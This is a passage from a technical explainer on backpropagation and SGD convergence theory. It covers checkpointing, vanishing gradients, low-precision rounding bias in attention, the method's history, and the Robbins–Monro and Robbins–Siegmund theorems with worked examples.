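The bound relies on the loss being a single number. If a function has m outputs and n inputs, its derivatives form an m × n table called the Jacobian, and reverse mode has to repeat its backward pass for each output. Griewank gives an example showing that no method can avoid the extra work in general. The function is b sin(aᵀx), where a is a list of n constants and b is a list of m constants. Computing it takes about n + m multiplications, since we can find the sum aᵀx, take its sine, and multiply the result by each entry of b. The Jacobian has nm entries, which are usually all different. With n = m = 1,000, computing the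 function takes about 2,000 multiplications, but computing the Jacobian means producing a million numbers.

Forward mode instead carries derivatives from the inputs towards the outputs and needs one pass per input. It's the better choice for a function with one input and many outputs, but training a network involves many inputs, the parameters, and a single output, the loss.

### Memory and checkpointing

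Backpropagation needs little arithmetic but extra memory. The gradient for Wₖ uses hₖ₋₁, and the recursion uses the slope at aₖ, so the computer has to keep these activations until the backward pass returns to layer k. According to Griewank, the simplest version's memory use grows with the number of operations in the forward pass. *NSP* (2026), on training with texts of varying lengths, notes that stored activations can take up most of the memory when the texts are long.

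Checkpointing saves memory by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. In a 100-layer network, for example, we might store only the input to every tenth layer. When the backward pass reaches a block of ten layers, we rerun that block from its stored input, use the activations, and discard them. This keeps roughly 20 layers' worth of activations in memory at any time instead of 100, but runs each layer forward twice. If the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, the total computation rises by a third.

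In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016), Chen, Xu and colleagues applied this to deep learning. For a network of n layers, their method needs memory proportional to √n and one extra forward pass. It cut the memory for a 1,000-layer image network from 48 to 7 gigabytes. Memory can be made to grow only with log n, but the extra forward computation then grows with n log n.

Current systems recompute more selectively. In the simplest setting, as *HyScale* (2026) describes it, the system keeps only each layer's input and reruns the layer just before its backward pass. Rerunning attention, the part of a transformer in which each token draws information from other tokens, can be wasteful because the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) therefore recommends leaving the core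 of attention out of recomputation for long texts and recomputing other parts first.

Recomputation can also be approximate. *Know What You Need* (Ahmed and Oyallon, 2026) uses information from the first forward pass to pick the most important components of a layer and recomputes only those. Choosing the components at random in the right way keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

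Each step of the recursion multiplies the error signal by weights and the slope of the activation function. Over many layers, these factors can shrink the signal to almost nothing or make it extremely large.

The slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), is never more than 0.25. In a chain of twenty sigmoid units with connecting weights of 1, backpropagation therefore multiplies the gradient by at most 0.25²⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, which leaves the first layer with too small a gradient to learn from. Multiplying the step size by a trillion might let the first layer learn, but it would make the last layer's updates far too large. Larger weights can offset the shrinkage, but they can also make the gradient grow too much. With weights of 8 and every slope at its maximum, the gradient doubles at each layer and is about a million times larger after twenty layers.

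Backpropagation computes the gradient correctly in both cases, and the size of the gradient reflects how sensitive the loss is to the early weights.

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) analysed the problem for networks that read a sequence one step at a time. These networks apply the same weight matrix at every step, so the factors can't easily cancel. If each step multiplies the state by 0.9, the effect of the starting state after 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If the multiplier is 1.1, the effect is about 117.

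For general networks of this kind, the gradient vanishes if the product of the weight matrix's largest singular value (the most it can stretch a vector) and the largest slope of φ is less than 1. The largest slope is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh. Pascanu and colleagues state the condition using the matrix's largest eigenvalue, but their proof relies on the largest singular value, which can be larger. For exploding gradients, they proposed clipping, which scales the gradient down to a fixed length whenever its length exceeds a threshold.

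The most important remedy for depth is the residual connection. Instead of replacing its input, a layer adds something to it:

output = input + F(input)

The derivative is now 1 + F′, so the error signal passes through almost unchanged even when F′ is close to zero. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) says that residual designs largely solve the vanishing and exploding gradients of early models.

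The problem comes back when a design interferes with that direct path. Post-Norm transformers, for example, rescale the activations after each addition. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) cites several analyses in which the gradient vanishes because it passes through every rescaling.

Hyper-connections, a recent design, widen the direct path into several parallel streams and mix them at each layer with a learned matrix. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, examined the product of these matrices in a model with 27 billion parameters. In the worst case, the product amplified signals by a factor of about 3,000, whereas the ideal factor is 1. Small gains at each layer can compound to nearly this much, since sixty successive gains of 1.14 multiply to about 2,600. The training loss surged around step 12,000, when the gradient also became unstable.

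Their solution forces each mixing matrix to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. A product of such matrices has the same property, so adding layers can't amplify the signal. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found the same pattern in separate experiments, where gradients exploded in the unconstrained version and were stable in four constrained versions.

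### Rounding errors in the gradient

Everything so far assumed exact arithmetic, but large training runs use numbers with few digits to save time and memory. The 16-bit format BF16 can represent very large and very small numbers, but it keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078.

Rounding errors that are as likely to be positive as negative do little harm because they average out over many operations and steps, but errors that tend to have the same sign add up. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) traced a training failure in GPT-2, an older language model, to such biased errors. People had reported for over two years that the model's loss could suddenly explode after several thousand steps of BF16 training with FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention efficiently.

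Qiu and Yao recorded the batches from a failed run and reused them in the same order, so that later runs differed only in their arithmetic. Replacing FlashAttention with ordinary attention in the second layer fixed training, and using FlashAttention only in that layer was enough to break it. In that layer, the forward pass often added negative numbers in a way that made rounding push the result lower, in one example from −4.7040 to −4.71875. The backward pass reused these rounded outputs, and the resulting gradient errors pointed in similar directions across tokens and steps, so they built up in the weights. A small change to the softmax, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic, removed the bias and kept training stable for 600,000 steps.

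Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, found a failure that is harder to notice. They trained a model with 450 million parameters on 50 billion tokens using FlashAttention-3. Training looked healthy for the first 25 billion tokens, then the gradient grew a thousandfold. The program never crashed or produced an invalid number, but the final loss was 0.2 higher than in a matching run that computed attention in 32-bit arithmetic.

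The cause involves a property of softmax. The entries of the gradient at its inputs add up to zero, as they did for the logits in the three-class example (0.665, −0.755, 0.090), and the same is true for attention scores. To get the gradient for a token's query (the vector that it compares with other tokens' "keys"), the program multiplies each entry of the attention-score gradient by the corresponding key and adds the results. If all the keys share a large common part, it cancels because the entries add up to zero. But rounding the entries to BF16 can leave a small nonzero sum, and the common part multiplied by that sum then remains in the query's gradient.

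Chen and colleagues give an example with four keys that all have 65,536 as their first coordinate. The exact entries are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0, which sum to 0. BF16 rounds the first entry to 1, so the sum becomes −3/1024. Multiplying this by 65,536 and by a scaling factor of 1/8 gives −24 for the first coordinate of the gradient, which should be 0.

On inputs captured from the two worst-affected layers, the median error in the query gradient was 773% of the gradient's own size. Repairing a known rounding problem in the forward pass stopped the explosion, but the error was still 219%, so training was stable even though the gradients were mostly wrong. Restoring the zero sum after rounding reduced the error to 0.34% and made each training step 4.7% slower. When Chen and colleagues tried Qiu and Yao's released fix in their own setting, the error was 1,307%, higher than with the unmodified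 program. Both studies used fairly small models, so neither shows how common such failures are in the largest training runs.

These failures also show that gradient checking can miss errors that depend on the input. According to Chen and colleagues, developers test attention programs on random, well-behaved inputs, but the errors become large only after training has made the keys large and concentrated attention on a single token. A test on inputs captured late in training would have found them.

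Four-bit formats make rounding much coarser. Suppose the nearest available numbers are 1 and 1.5, and a gradient entry is 1.1. Rounding to the nearest always gives 1. Stochastic rounding gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 1.5 with probability 0.2, so the average is 1.1. This matters because a consistent bias in the gradient can keep pointing descent in the wrong direction, as *Quartet II* (2026) explains. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) found that a 12-billion-parameter model needed stochastic rounding of its gradients to converge, but that stochastic rounding did harm in the forward pass because it makes individual rounding errors larger.

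*UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies stochastic rounding only to the incoming error signal in the two backward matrix products. Each product is linear in that signal, so this rounding adds no bias to the product. But the method rounds the weights and stored activations to the nearest value, so the result is a biased estimate of the gradient that exact arithmetic would give. Convergence theorems for SGD that assume unbiased gradients therefore apply only approximately here.

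### Who invented backpropagation

Several people found the method independently, often while working on something other than neural networks. Baydin and colleagues trace its essence to optimal control theory around 1960, when Lev Pontryagin and others studied how to steer a system that changes over time. Equations in that theory are also solved backwards from the final outcome.

Griewank credits the reverse mode for ordinary computer programs to G. M. Ostrovskii, who used it in models of chemical processes and published it with co-workers in 1971. By Griewank's account, Ostrovskii discovered it about five years before Seppo Linnainmaa, who thought of it in 1970. Many people cite Linnainmaa's work of that year as the first published description.

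Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors affect the result of a long calculation. If the value uᵢ is off by a small amount, the final result is off by about ūᵢ times that amount, so the reverse mode shows which rounding errors matter. He didn't promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and he didn't publish it in English until 1976.

Paul Werbos gave a more formal version for discrete steps in 1974, and later compared forward and reverse propagation with neural networks in mind. In 1980, Bert Speelpenning wrote the first program that performed the transformation automatically. Griewank rediscovered the method in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be evaluated with about the same amount of computation as the function.

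Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made the method famous among neural network researchers with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants, but didn't mention Linnainmaa or Werbos. Their contribution was evidence that hidden units trained this way learn useful features that nobody had specified.

### The 1986 experiments

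Unlike in today's training, Rumelhart and colleagues minimised squared error in these experiments and summed the gradient over all the examples before each update, so there was no sampling noise. They mentioned updating after every example as an alternative. Each update in the experiments also included a fraction of the previous one, a technique now called momentum.

In the first task, the network had to classify rows of six zeros and ones by whether they were symmetrical about their centre. No single input gives evidence about symmetry, so the network needs hidden units. With two, it learned the task after 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible patterns.

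In the learned solution, each hidden unit's weights on mirror-image inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. On each side of the centre, the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each of the eight possible half-patterns a different total, so only its mirror image can cancel it. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find a solution, but it could not test how well the network handles new cases because training used every possible pattern.

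Unlike the first task, the second tested the network on facts it had not seen in training. Two family trees, one English and one Italian, had the same structure and 12 people each, and together gave 104 facts of the form "Colin has sister Charlotte". Given a person and a relationship, the network had to name the other person. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the facts, it answered the remaining four correctly.

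Four test cases provide little evidence, since a network that was right only half the time would get all four right with probability 1/16. The hidden units are more informative, because each person had a separate input that did not indicate nationality or age. Yet of the six units that encoded people, one mainly distinguished English from Italian, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so the network represented each English person much like their Italian counterpart and could apply what it learned from one tree to the other.

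## The Robbins–Monro procedure and why it converges

Apart from rounding, backpropagation gives the exact gradient for whichever examples we choose. SGD chooses a few at random, so each update uses a gradient that matches the full-data gradient only on average. Well before networks were trained this way, statisticians had worked out conditions under which this kind of procedure converges.

In *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951), Robbins and Monro considered an experiment with an adjustable setting θ, such as a dose. Each trial gives a random response y, whose average at setting θ is M(θ). The experimenter knows that M increases with θ but doesn't know its formula, and wants to find the setting θ* at which M equals a target c.

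A naive approach, described in *Stochastic Approximation Algorithms (Including Stochastic Gradient Descent)* (2007), is to run many trials at one setting, average the responses, and then repeat this at other settings to build up a picture of M. This uses up many trials at settings far from θ*. Robbins and Monro instead changed the setting after every trial:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + αₙ(c − yₙ)

The procedure lowers the setting when the response is above the target and raises it when the response is below. The experimenter fixes the positive step sizes αₙ in advance. At θ* the average response equals the target, so the average move is zero.

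### Doses and responses

In the paper's example, each subject has a tolerance, the smallest dose that produces a response. The experimenter can't measure tolerances, but can give a dose and see whether the subject responds (y = 1) or not (y = 0). M(θ) is then the fraction of the population that responds to dose θ.

Suppose we want the dose at which half the population responds, and we start at 10 mg with αₙ = 4/n. The first subject doesn't respond, so the dose rises by 4 × 0.5 to 12. The second responds, so the dose falls by 2 × 0.5 to 11. The third also responds, so the dose falls by 1.33 × 0.5 to 10.33. If we wanted the dose at which 90% respond, a failure to respond would raise the dose by 0.9αₙ and a response would lower it by 0.1αₙ. These moves balance on average when responses are nine times as common as failures.

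The method needs no formula for the dose–response curve, which Robbins and Monro saw as its main advantage. They did not claim it was efficient, and expected better estimators to exist for any particular curve.

Robbins and Monro also noted that it can be more convenient to test a group of r subjects at the same dose before changing it. The update then uses the average of the r responses, as with a minibatch of size r today, and the convergence theorem still applies.

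With a target of one half, the example is SGD on a negative log-likelihood, although Robbins and Monro did not describe it that way. Let z be a subject's tolerance. The derivative of ½|θ − z| with respect to θ is +½ if the dose exceeds the tolerance and −½ if it falls short, which equals y − ½. The update therefore follows the gradient of an absolute error, which is the loss for a Laplace distribution. The experimenter never sees z but can still compute the gradient, because it depends only on whether z is above or below the dose.

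### What the 1951 theorem assumed

Robbins and Monro required the responses to stay within fixed bounds. This condition allows responses of zero or one but rules out Gaussian noise, which can be arbitrarily large. They suggested that bounded variance might be enough, but did not know whether their theorems would still hold. *Revisiting Stochastic Approximation and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Karandikar, Rao and Vidyasagar, 2025) describes the original theorem as assuming independent, identically distributed noise with finite variance, which is not what the 1951 paper assumed.

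The main theorem also requires that M never decreases and has a positive slope at θ*. A second version allows M to jump over the target if it stays at least a fixed distance below the target to the left of θ* and at least that far above it to the right.

The step sizes have to satisfy two conditions:

α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … is finite

α₂/α₁ + α₃/(α₁ + α₂) + α₄/(α₁ + α₂ + α₃) + … is infinite

Robbins and Monro called such sequences "type 1/n", because αₙ = 1/n satisfies both conditions. Textbooks now replace the second condition with a simpler one, that α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … is infinite, and call the resulting pair the Robbins–Monro conditions.

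The original second condition is equivalent to requiring that the step sizes have an infinite sum, though it looks stricter. If the step sizes have a finite sum, the ratios do too, because no denominator is smaller than α₁. If the step sizes have an infinite sum, their running total doubles infinitely many times. The steps added during each doubling make up at least half of the new total, and none of their denominators exceeds that total, so their ratios add at least one half each time and have an infinite sum. Steps such as 1/n^(3/4), which shrink more slowly than 1/n, also count as "type 1/n".

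Under these assumptions, θₙ converges to θ* in mean square from any starting point, and therefore also in probability.

### The proof

The proof, which the paper credits to Robbins, follows the average squared error. Let bₙ be the average of (θₙ − θ*)² over all possible runs. Subtracting θ* from both sides of the update and squaring gives

(θₙ₊₁ − θ*)² = (θₙ − θ*)² − 2αₙ(θₙ − θ*)(yₙ − c) + αₙ²(yₙ − c)²

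Now average over all possible runs:

bₙ₊₁ = bₙ − 2αₙdₙ + αₙ²eₙ

Here dₙ is the average of (θₙ − θ*)(M(θₙ) − c). It is never negative, because M is above the target to the right of θ* and below it to the left. The term with dₙ represents the pull towards θ*, and the other new term represents the effect of the noise. In the noise term, eₙ is the average of (yₙ − c)², which stays below some constant because the responses are bounded. The pull term is proportional to the step size and the noise term to its square, so shrinking the steps reduces the noise term faster.

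Adding up the first n steps gives

bₙ₊₁ = b₁ − 2(α₁d₁ + … + αₙdₙ) + (α₁²e₁ + … + αₙ²eₙ)

The first condition on the step sizes keeps the total noise finite. Since bₙ₊₁ can't be negative, the total pull can't exceed b₁ plus the total noise, so the total pull is finite too. Therefore bₙ converges to some limit b.

It remains to show that b is zero. Suppose first that M is steep everywhere, so that |M(θ) − c| is at least m|θ − θ*| for some positive m. Then dₙ is at least mbₙ, and since the total pull is finite, α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … is finite too. If b were positive, bₙ would eventually stay above b/2, and this sum would be infinite because the step sizes have an infinite sum. So b must be zero.

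A dose–response curve can't be steep everywhere, because the fraction that responds never exceeds 1. Robbins handled this by bounding how far a run could be from θ*. Each move is at most a constant times the step size, so after n − 1 moves the distance from θ* is at most the starting distance plus a constant times α₁ + … + αₙ₋₁. Within that range, we can replace m by a number that shrinks no faster than the reciprocal of this bound. The last step of the proof then requires the sum of αₙ/(α₁ + … + αₙ₋₁) to be infinite, which is the second condition in its original form.

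### SGD as a special case

To get SGD, let M be the gradient of the expected loss, set the target to zero, and let the response be gₙ, the gradient on a randomly drawn example. The update becomes

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − αₙgₙ

With a single parameter, the loss is convex if M is increasing. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, gₙ is the gradient of −ln p for one example, and SGD searches for the parameter value at which these gradients average to zero. *Stochastic Approximation Algorithms (Including Stochastic Gradient Descent)* remarks that "a truly shocking amount of computing power" now goes into this search.

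The loss that SGD minimises depends on where the examples come from. Weissmann distinguishes drawing a fresh example for every update, which gives noisy gradients of the population loss, from drawing repeatedly from a fixed data set, which gives noisy gradients of the training loss. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads in seven of ten tosses. SGD's estimate of the probability of heads approaches 0.7 if it keeps redrawing from those ten tosses, and 0.5 if every update uses a new toss.

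The gradient estimate must be right on average, and for a randomly drawn minibatch this is easy to prove. Suppose the data set has n examples, whose gradients at the current parameters are g₁, …, gₙ. The full gradient is their average, ḡ. If we draw one example, with every example equally likely, the expected gradient is

(1/n)g₁ + … + (1/n)gₙ = ḡ

A minibatch gradient is the average of B such draws. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected minibatch gradient is (ḡ + … + ḡ)/B = ḡ.

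This step doesn't require the draws to be independent, so it also works if no example can appear twice in a minibatch. For instance, at θ = 0.5, a minibatch of two of the ten tosses drawn without replacement has two heads with probability 42/90 (gradient −2), two tails with probability 6/90 (gradient +2), and one of each with probability 42/90 (gradient 0). The expected gradient is −0.8, which equals the full gradient.

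After the first update, the parameters are random. But the argument still holds, whatever the earlier minibatches were, if each new minibatch is drawn independently of them. For the population loss, we also need the gradient of an expected value to equal the expected value of the gradient. Weissmann states this as a lemma under conditions on the size of the gradients.

Many training programs break the assumption by shuffling the data and going through it in order instead of drawing afresh each time. If seven of the ten tosses are heads and those seven come first, the next must be a tail, so its expected gradient given the past is no longer the full gradient.

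The other is gradient clipping. The coin's gradient is −1/θ for a head and 1/(1 − θ) for a tail, both larger than 1 in size. If we clip them to length 1, the average is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4 for every θ, so SGD with one toss per update pushes θ towards 1 instead of 0.7. In effect, clipping replaces the likelihood with the absolute error, which is lowest at θ = 1. A higher threshold would do less damage, because it would leave most gradients unchanged when θ is near 0.7.

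### The running mean

For the mean of a Gaussian distribution, SGD can find the maximum likelihood estimate exactly. With σ = 1, the gradient of the loss on observation yₙ is θ − yₙ. Writing θₙ for the estimate after n observations and using a step size of 1/n, we get

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + (yₙ − θₙ₋₁)/n

Suppose the observations are 2, 4, 3 and 7. The first step has size 1, so it moves the estimate to 2 wherever it started. The second moves it to 2 + (4 − 2)/2 = 3, the third leaves it at 3, and the fourth moves it to 3 + (7 − 3)/4 = 4. Each estimate is the average of the observations so far.

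The average is the maximum likelihood estimate of a Gaussian mean, so after each observation SGD gives the same estimate as a calculation from all the data so far. This works because the new average is (n − 1)/n times the old average plus yₙ/n. For most other losses, a single pass with steps of 1/n only approximates the maximum likelihood estimate, and the accuracy depends on the constant that multiplies 1/n.

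The same example shows what happens if the steps shrink too fast. With steps of 1/(n + 1)², which are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum of the step sizes is only about 0.645. Each step multiplies the average error by 1 − 1/(n + 1)², so after n steps the remaining fraction is

(3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × … = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1))

This falls towards one half and never goes below it. If the true mean is 4 and we start from 0, the average estimate never gets past 2, however much data we collect.

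With a constant step size of 0.1, the starting point stops mattering, but the variance of the estimate settles at about 5% of the variance of a single observation.

The finite sum of squares is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary. With steps of 1/√n, the squares are 1/n and their sum is infinite, yet the average squared error for the Gaussian mean still goes to zero.

### Noisy measurements of the function itself

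In 1952, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz considered an experimenter who wants to find the maximum of a function but can measure only its height, with noise. They estimated the slope from measurements on both sides of the current setting. For a minimum, the update is

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − αₙ(y⁺ − y⁻)/(2hₙ)

where y⁺ and y⁻ are noisy measurements at θₙ + hₙ and θₙ − hₙ. As *An Adaptive Multidimensional Version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm* describes it, they assumed that the function had a single maximum and was strongly concave, which means that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

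The spacing hₙ has to shrink to zero, because otherwise the slope estimate can stay biased. But dividing by a smaller hₙ magnifies the noise. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and hₙ = 0.1, the slope estimate has a standard deviation of about 7. So the steps have to shrink faster than the spacing. Karandikar and colleagues list the conditions, which include a finite sum of (αₙ/hₙ)². Steps of 1/n with a spacing of 1/n^(1/3) satisfy them all.

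Backpropagation avoids this problem by computing the gradient on a random example directly, so the noise in that gradient doesn't grow as training continues. Training a network with SGD is therefore a Robbins–Monro problem. *Stochastic Approximation Algorithms (Including Stochastic Gradient Descent)* speculates that Kiefer and Wolfowitz may have found the idea of a random sample of the gradient far-fetched.

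### Convergence of a single run

Blum (1954), in *Approximation Methods which Converge with Probability one*, proved that both the Robbins–Monro and the Kiefer–Wolfowitz procedures converge almost surely, under weaker conditions than earlier papers required. Later that year, Blum's *Multidimensional Stochastic Approximation Methods* (1954) extended the results to several unknowns, as any model with more than one parameter requires.

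*On Stochastic Approximation* (Dvoretzky, 1956) treated the procedures as special cases of a method that would converge without noise, with random errors added at each step. If those errors have mean zero given the past and their variances have a finite sum, the method still converges, both in mean square and almost surely. This result covers the Robbins–Monro procedure with bounded variance in place of bounded responses, so it settles the question Robbins and Monro had left open. Blum had already proved almost sure convergence under the same assumptions.

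One of those assumptions is that M grows no faster than a straight line. Dvoretzky shows why this assumption is needed with a noise-free example in which M(θ) = θ|θ|, the target is zero, the steps are 1/n and the starting point is 3. The first step gives 3 − 9 = −6, the second gives −6 + 36/2 = 12, and the third gives 12 − 144/3 = −36. The estimates grow in magnitude without limit, even though the steps satisfy both Robbins–Monro conditions.

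This M is the gradient of the convex function |θ|³/3, whose only minimum is at zero, so the two conditions on the step sizes are not enough even for a convex loss. Dvoretzky thought this would cause no trouble in practice, because an experimenter usually knows an interval that contains θ*. Outside the interval, the experimenter can replace the response by +1 or −1, so that the update always moves back toward the interval by a limited step.

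E. G. Gladyshev gave a simpler route to almost sure convergence in 1965. According to Karandikar and colleagues, this was the first convergence proof for stochastic approximation to use supermartingales, random quantities whose expected next value is never greater than their current value. It was also the first to prove that the parameters stay bounded instead of assuming it. A finite sum of squared step sizes is enough to keep them bounded, and an infinite sum of step sizes then makes them converge. (Another approach, which compares a run with the solution of a differential equation, handles several stationary points more easily.)

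### The Robbins–Siegmund theorem

Robbins and David Siegmund turned Gladyshev's approach into a general theorem in 1971. Let Vₖ be a measure of the error after k updates, such as the squared distance from the minimum. Suppose that

E[Vₖ₊₁ | past] ≤ (1 + Aₖ)Vₖ + Bₖ − Cₖ

where the left side is the expected next error given everything that has happened so far. None of the quantities can be negative, and all those on the right side are known by step k. If the Aₖ and the Bₖ each have a finite sum with probability one, then with probability one

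- Vₖ converges to a finite limit, and
- the sum of the Cₖ is finite.

The error may grow at some steps, by a factor Aₖ or an amount Bₖ, as long as the total allowed growth is finite. Cₖ is the expected progress.

The proof, which Weissmann gives in full, turns Vₖ into a supermartingale, a quantity that isn't expected to rise. It divides by (1 + A₀)(1 + A₁)…(1 + Aₖ₋₁) to remove the growth factors, then subtracts the rescaled Bₖ accumulated so far and adds the rescaled Cₖ. Joseph Doob proved that a supermartingale with a fixed lower bound converges almost surely. The total of the Bₖ can differ from run to run, so there may be no single lower bound. The proof therefore stops each run when its total passes a threshold, applies Doob's theorem, and then lets the threshold grow.

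To apply the theorem to SGD, let J be a convex loss with its minimum at θ*, and let Vₖ be the squared distance ‖θₖ − θ*‖². Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that the noise in the stochastic gradient gₖ has a variance of at most s². Expanding the square as Robbins did gives

E[Vₖ₊₁ | past] = Vₖ − 2αₖ∇J(θₖ)·(θₖ − θ*) + αₖ²E[‖gₖ‖² | past]

where ∇J is the full gradient. The last expected value is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the noise, which is at most L²Vₖ + s². A convex function never lies below its tangents, so ∇J(θₖ)·(θₖ − θ*) is at least J(θₖ) − J(θ*). Therefore

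E[Vₖ₊₁ | past] ≤ (1 + L²αₖ²)Vₖ + s²αₖ² − 2αₖ(J(θₖ) − J(θ*))

This has the form the theorem requires, with Aₖ = L²αₖ² and Bₖ = s²αₖ². Both have finite sums because the squared step sizes do. So the distance from θ* converges, and the sum of αₖ(J(θₖ) − J(θ*)) is finite. Since the step sizes themselves have an infinite sum, the loss must come arbitrarily close to its minimum again and again.

The parameters stay bounded, so if θ* is the only minimum, they must come arbitrarily close to it at those moments. Their distance from θ* converges, so the limit must be zero. If the loss has a flat bottom with many minima, a slightly longer argument shows that each run converges to one of them.

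The coin example satisfies these assumptions if we use the log-odds w as the parameter. The gradient for a single toss is again the prediction minus the outcome. Its variance over the ten tosses is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and L is 0.25, the steepest slope of the sigmoid. SGD therefore converges to ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 with probability one. If all ten tosses had been heads, the loss would have no minimum at any finite w, and the argument would not apply.

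The theorem does not give a rate of convergence. Neri, Pischke and Powell (2026) derive explicit rates in *An Abstract Effective Convergence Theorem for Stochastic Processes* for cases where the solution is unique in a suitable quantitative sense. They note that without some such assumption, it is only possible to get weaker bounds on how long the error can keep fluctuating.

### When the error terms don't have a finite sum

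In the application to SGD, Bₖ is proportional to αₖ² because the noise averages to zero. If it were proportional to αₖ, the Robbins–Monro conditions would no longer guarantee a finite sum. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly this can go wrong. In their example the error starts at zero and follows

Vₙ₊₁ = (1 − αₙ)Vₙ + Xₙ₊₁

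with αₙ = 1/(n + 1)^(3/4), which satisfies both conditions. The random term Xₙ₊₁ is usually zero, but with probability 1/(n + 1) it jumps to (n + 1)^(1/4). After the first step, the average of Vₙ over all runs is exactly 1. Yet the probabilities 1/(n + 1) have an infinite sum, so almost every run has infinitely many jumps, and the jumps grow without limit. The ten-thousandth has a size of 10 and a probability of one in ten thousand. Liu and colleagues prove that if each change in the error is at most a constant times αₙ(Vₙ + 1), this can't happen and the error approaches a bounded interval instead.

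Biased gradients can produce error terms of this kind. If rounding adds 0.1 to every gradient in the Gaussian mean example, SGD with steps of 1/n converges to the true mean minus 0.1, because shrinking the steps removes the noise but not the bias.

### Applying the theory to networks

Shun-ichi Amari proposed training multilayer networks by stochastic gradient descent in *A Theory of Adaptive Pattern Classifiers* (1967), almost twenty years before the experiments of Rumelhart and colleagues. Amari also showed that, near a minimum and with a small constant step size, the parameters on average approach the minimum exponentially fast. Larger steps speed this up, but the variance of the remaining fluctuations grows in proportion to the step size.

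White explicitly connected backpropagation to the Robbins–Monro procedure in 1989. Updating a network's weights after every example is a way to search for weights at which the expected gradient is zero. White used results from stochastic approximation to show that, with independent examples, suitably decreasing steps and smooth activation functions, the weights either approach the set of stationary points or grow without limit. The result doesn't require a convex loss, but it also doesn't establish that training finds the lowest loss.

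### Noise without a finite variance

The convergence proofs above all require the noise to have finite variance, except the original, which required bounded responses. The running mean suggests that a weaker condition could be enough. When SGD estimates a mean with steps of 1/n, it computes the average of the observations. By the strong law of large numbers, the average of independent observations from the same distribution converges to the true mean whenever that mean is finite.

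Karandikar and colleagues extended this reasoning to other equations. With steps of 1/n, they proved almost sure convergence when the errors are independent and come from a single distribution with mean zero and a finite average size. This allows errors with infinite variance, which the older theorems don't cover. The variance is infinite, for example, when the probability of an error larger than x falls like 1/x^1.5. For errors with a symmetric distribution, they proved convergence in some cases even without a finite mean, using steps that shrink slightly faster than 1/n.

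In return, they needed a strong assumption about the function. In terms of the gradient, there must be a fixed step size b and a number ρ below 1 such that a noiseless step of size b, from any starting point, reduces the distance from θ* to at most ρ times what it was:

‖θ − θ* − b∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ*‖

The gradient can therefore be zero only at θ*. The condition holds if the curvature of the loss lies between two positive constants everywhere, but it fails even for the coin when the parameter is the log-odds w. The magnitude of that gradient never exceeds 0.7, so with a fixed step size, the fraction of the distance to the minimum that a step covers shrinks toward zero as the distance grows. Weight decay restores the condition by adding a penalty on w². The two-weight coin fails the condition more seriously, because its gradient is zero at the saddle and at every point on the curve of minima.

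The theorem that the paper describes as being about SGD covers the Kiefer–Wolfowitz setting, in which one estimates the gradient from noisy values of the function. It also assumes that the gradient is zero at only one point, the global minimum. SGD with gradients from backpropagation instead falls under the paper's theorem on stochastic approximation.

### Computer-checked proofs

Convergence proofs of this kind are easy to get wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists published errors in reinforcement learning theory, including a major gap in the first edition of a standard textbook on stochastic approximation. Zhang therefore wrote proofs in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

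The project includes a special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, in which

E[Vₙ₊₁ | past] ≤ (1 − Tₙ)Vₙ + KTₙ²

for a constant K and fixed numbers Tₙ that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. Lean confirmed that Vₙ then goes to zero with probability one. This is enough for the Gaussian mean, where Tₙ is the step size, and for other losses whose curvature never falls below a positive constant. It doesn't cover convex losses in general, because it requires the expected error to shrink by a definite fraction at each step, apart from the noise.

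Zhang used the result to verify that two well-known reinforcement learning algorithms converge. The hardest part was working with expected values given the past. One formula that a person would write down immediately took about 1,000 lines of code, roughly a tenth of the project. Other researchers had already checked Dvoretzky's theorem with the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), which studies how fast SGD converges on smooth convex losses, includes a Lean formalization of its main results.

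## How precise the estimate is: step-size constants and averaging

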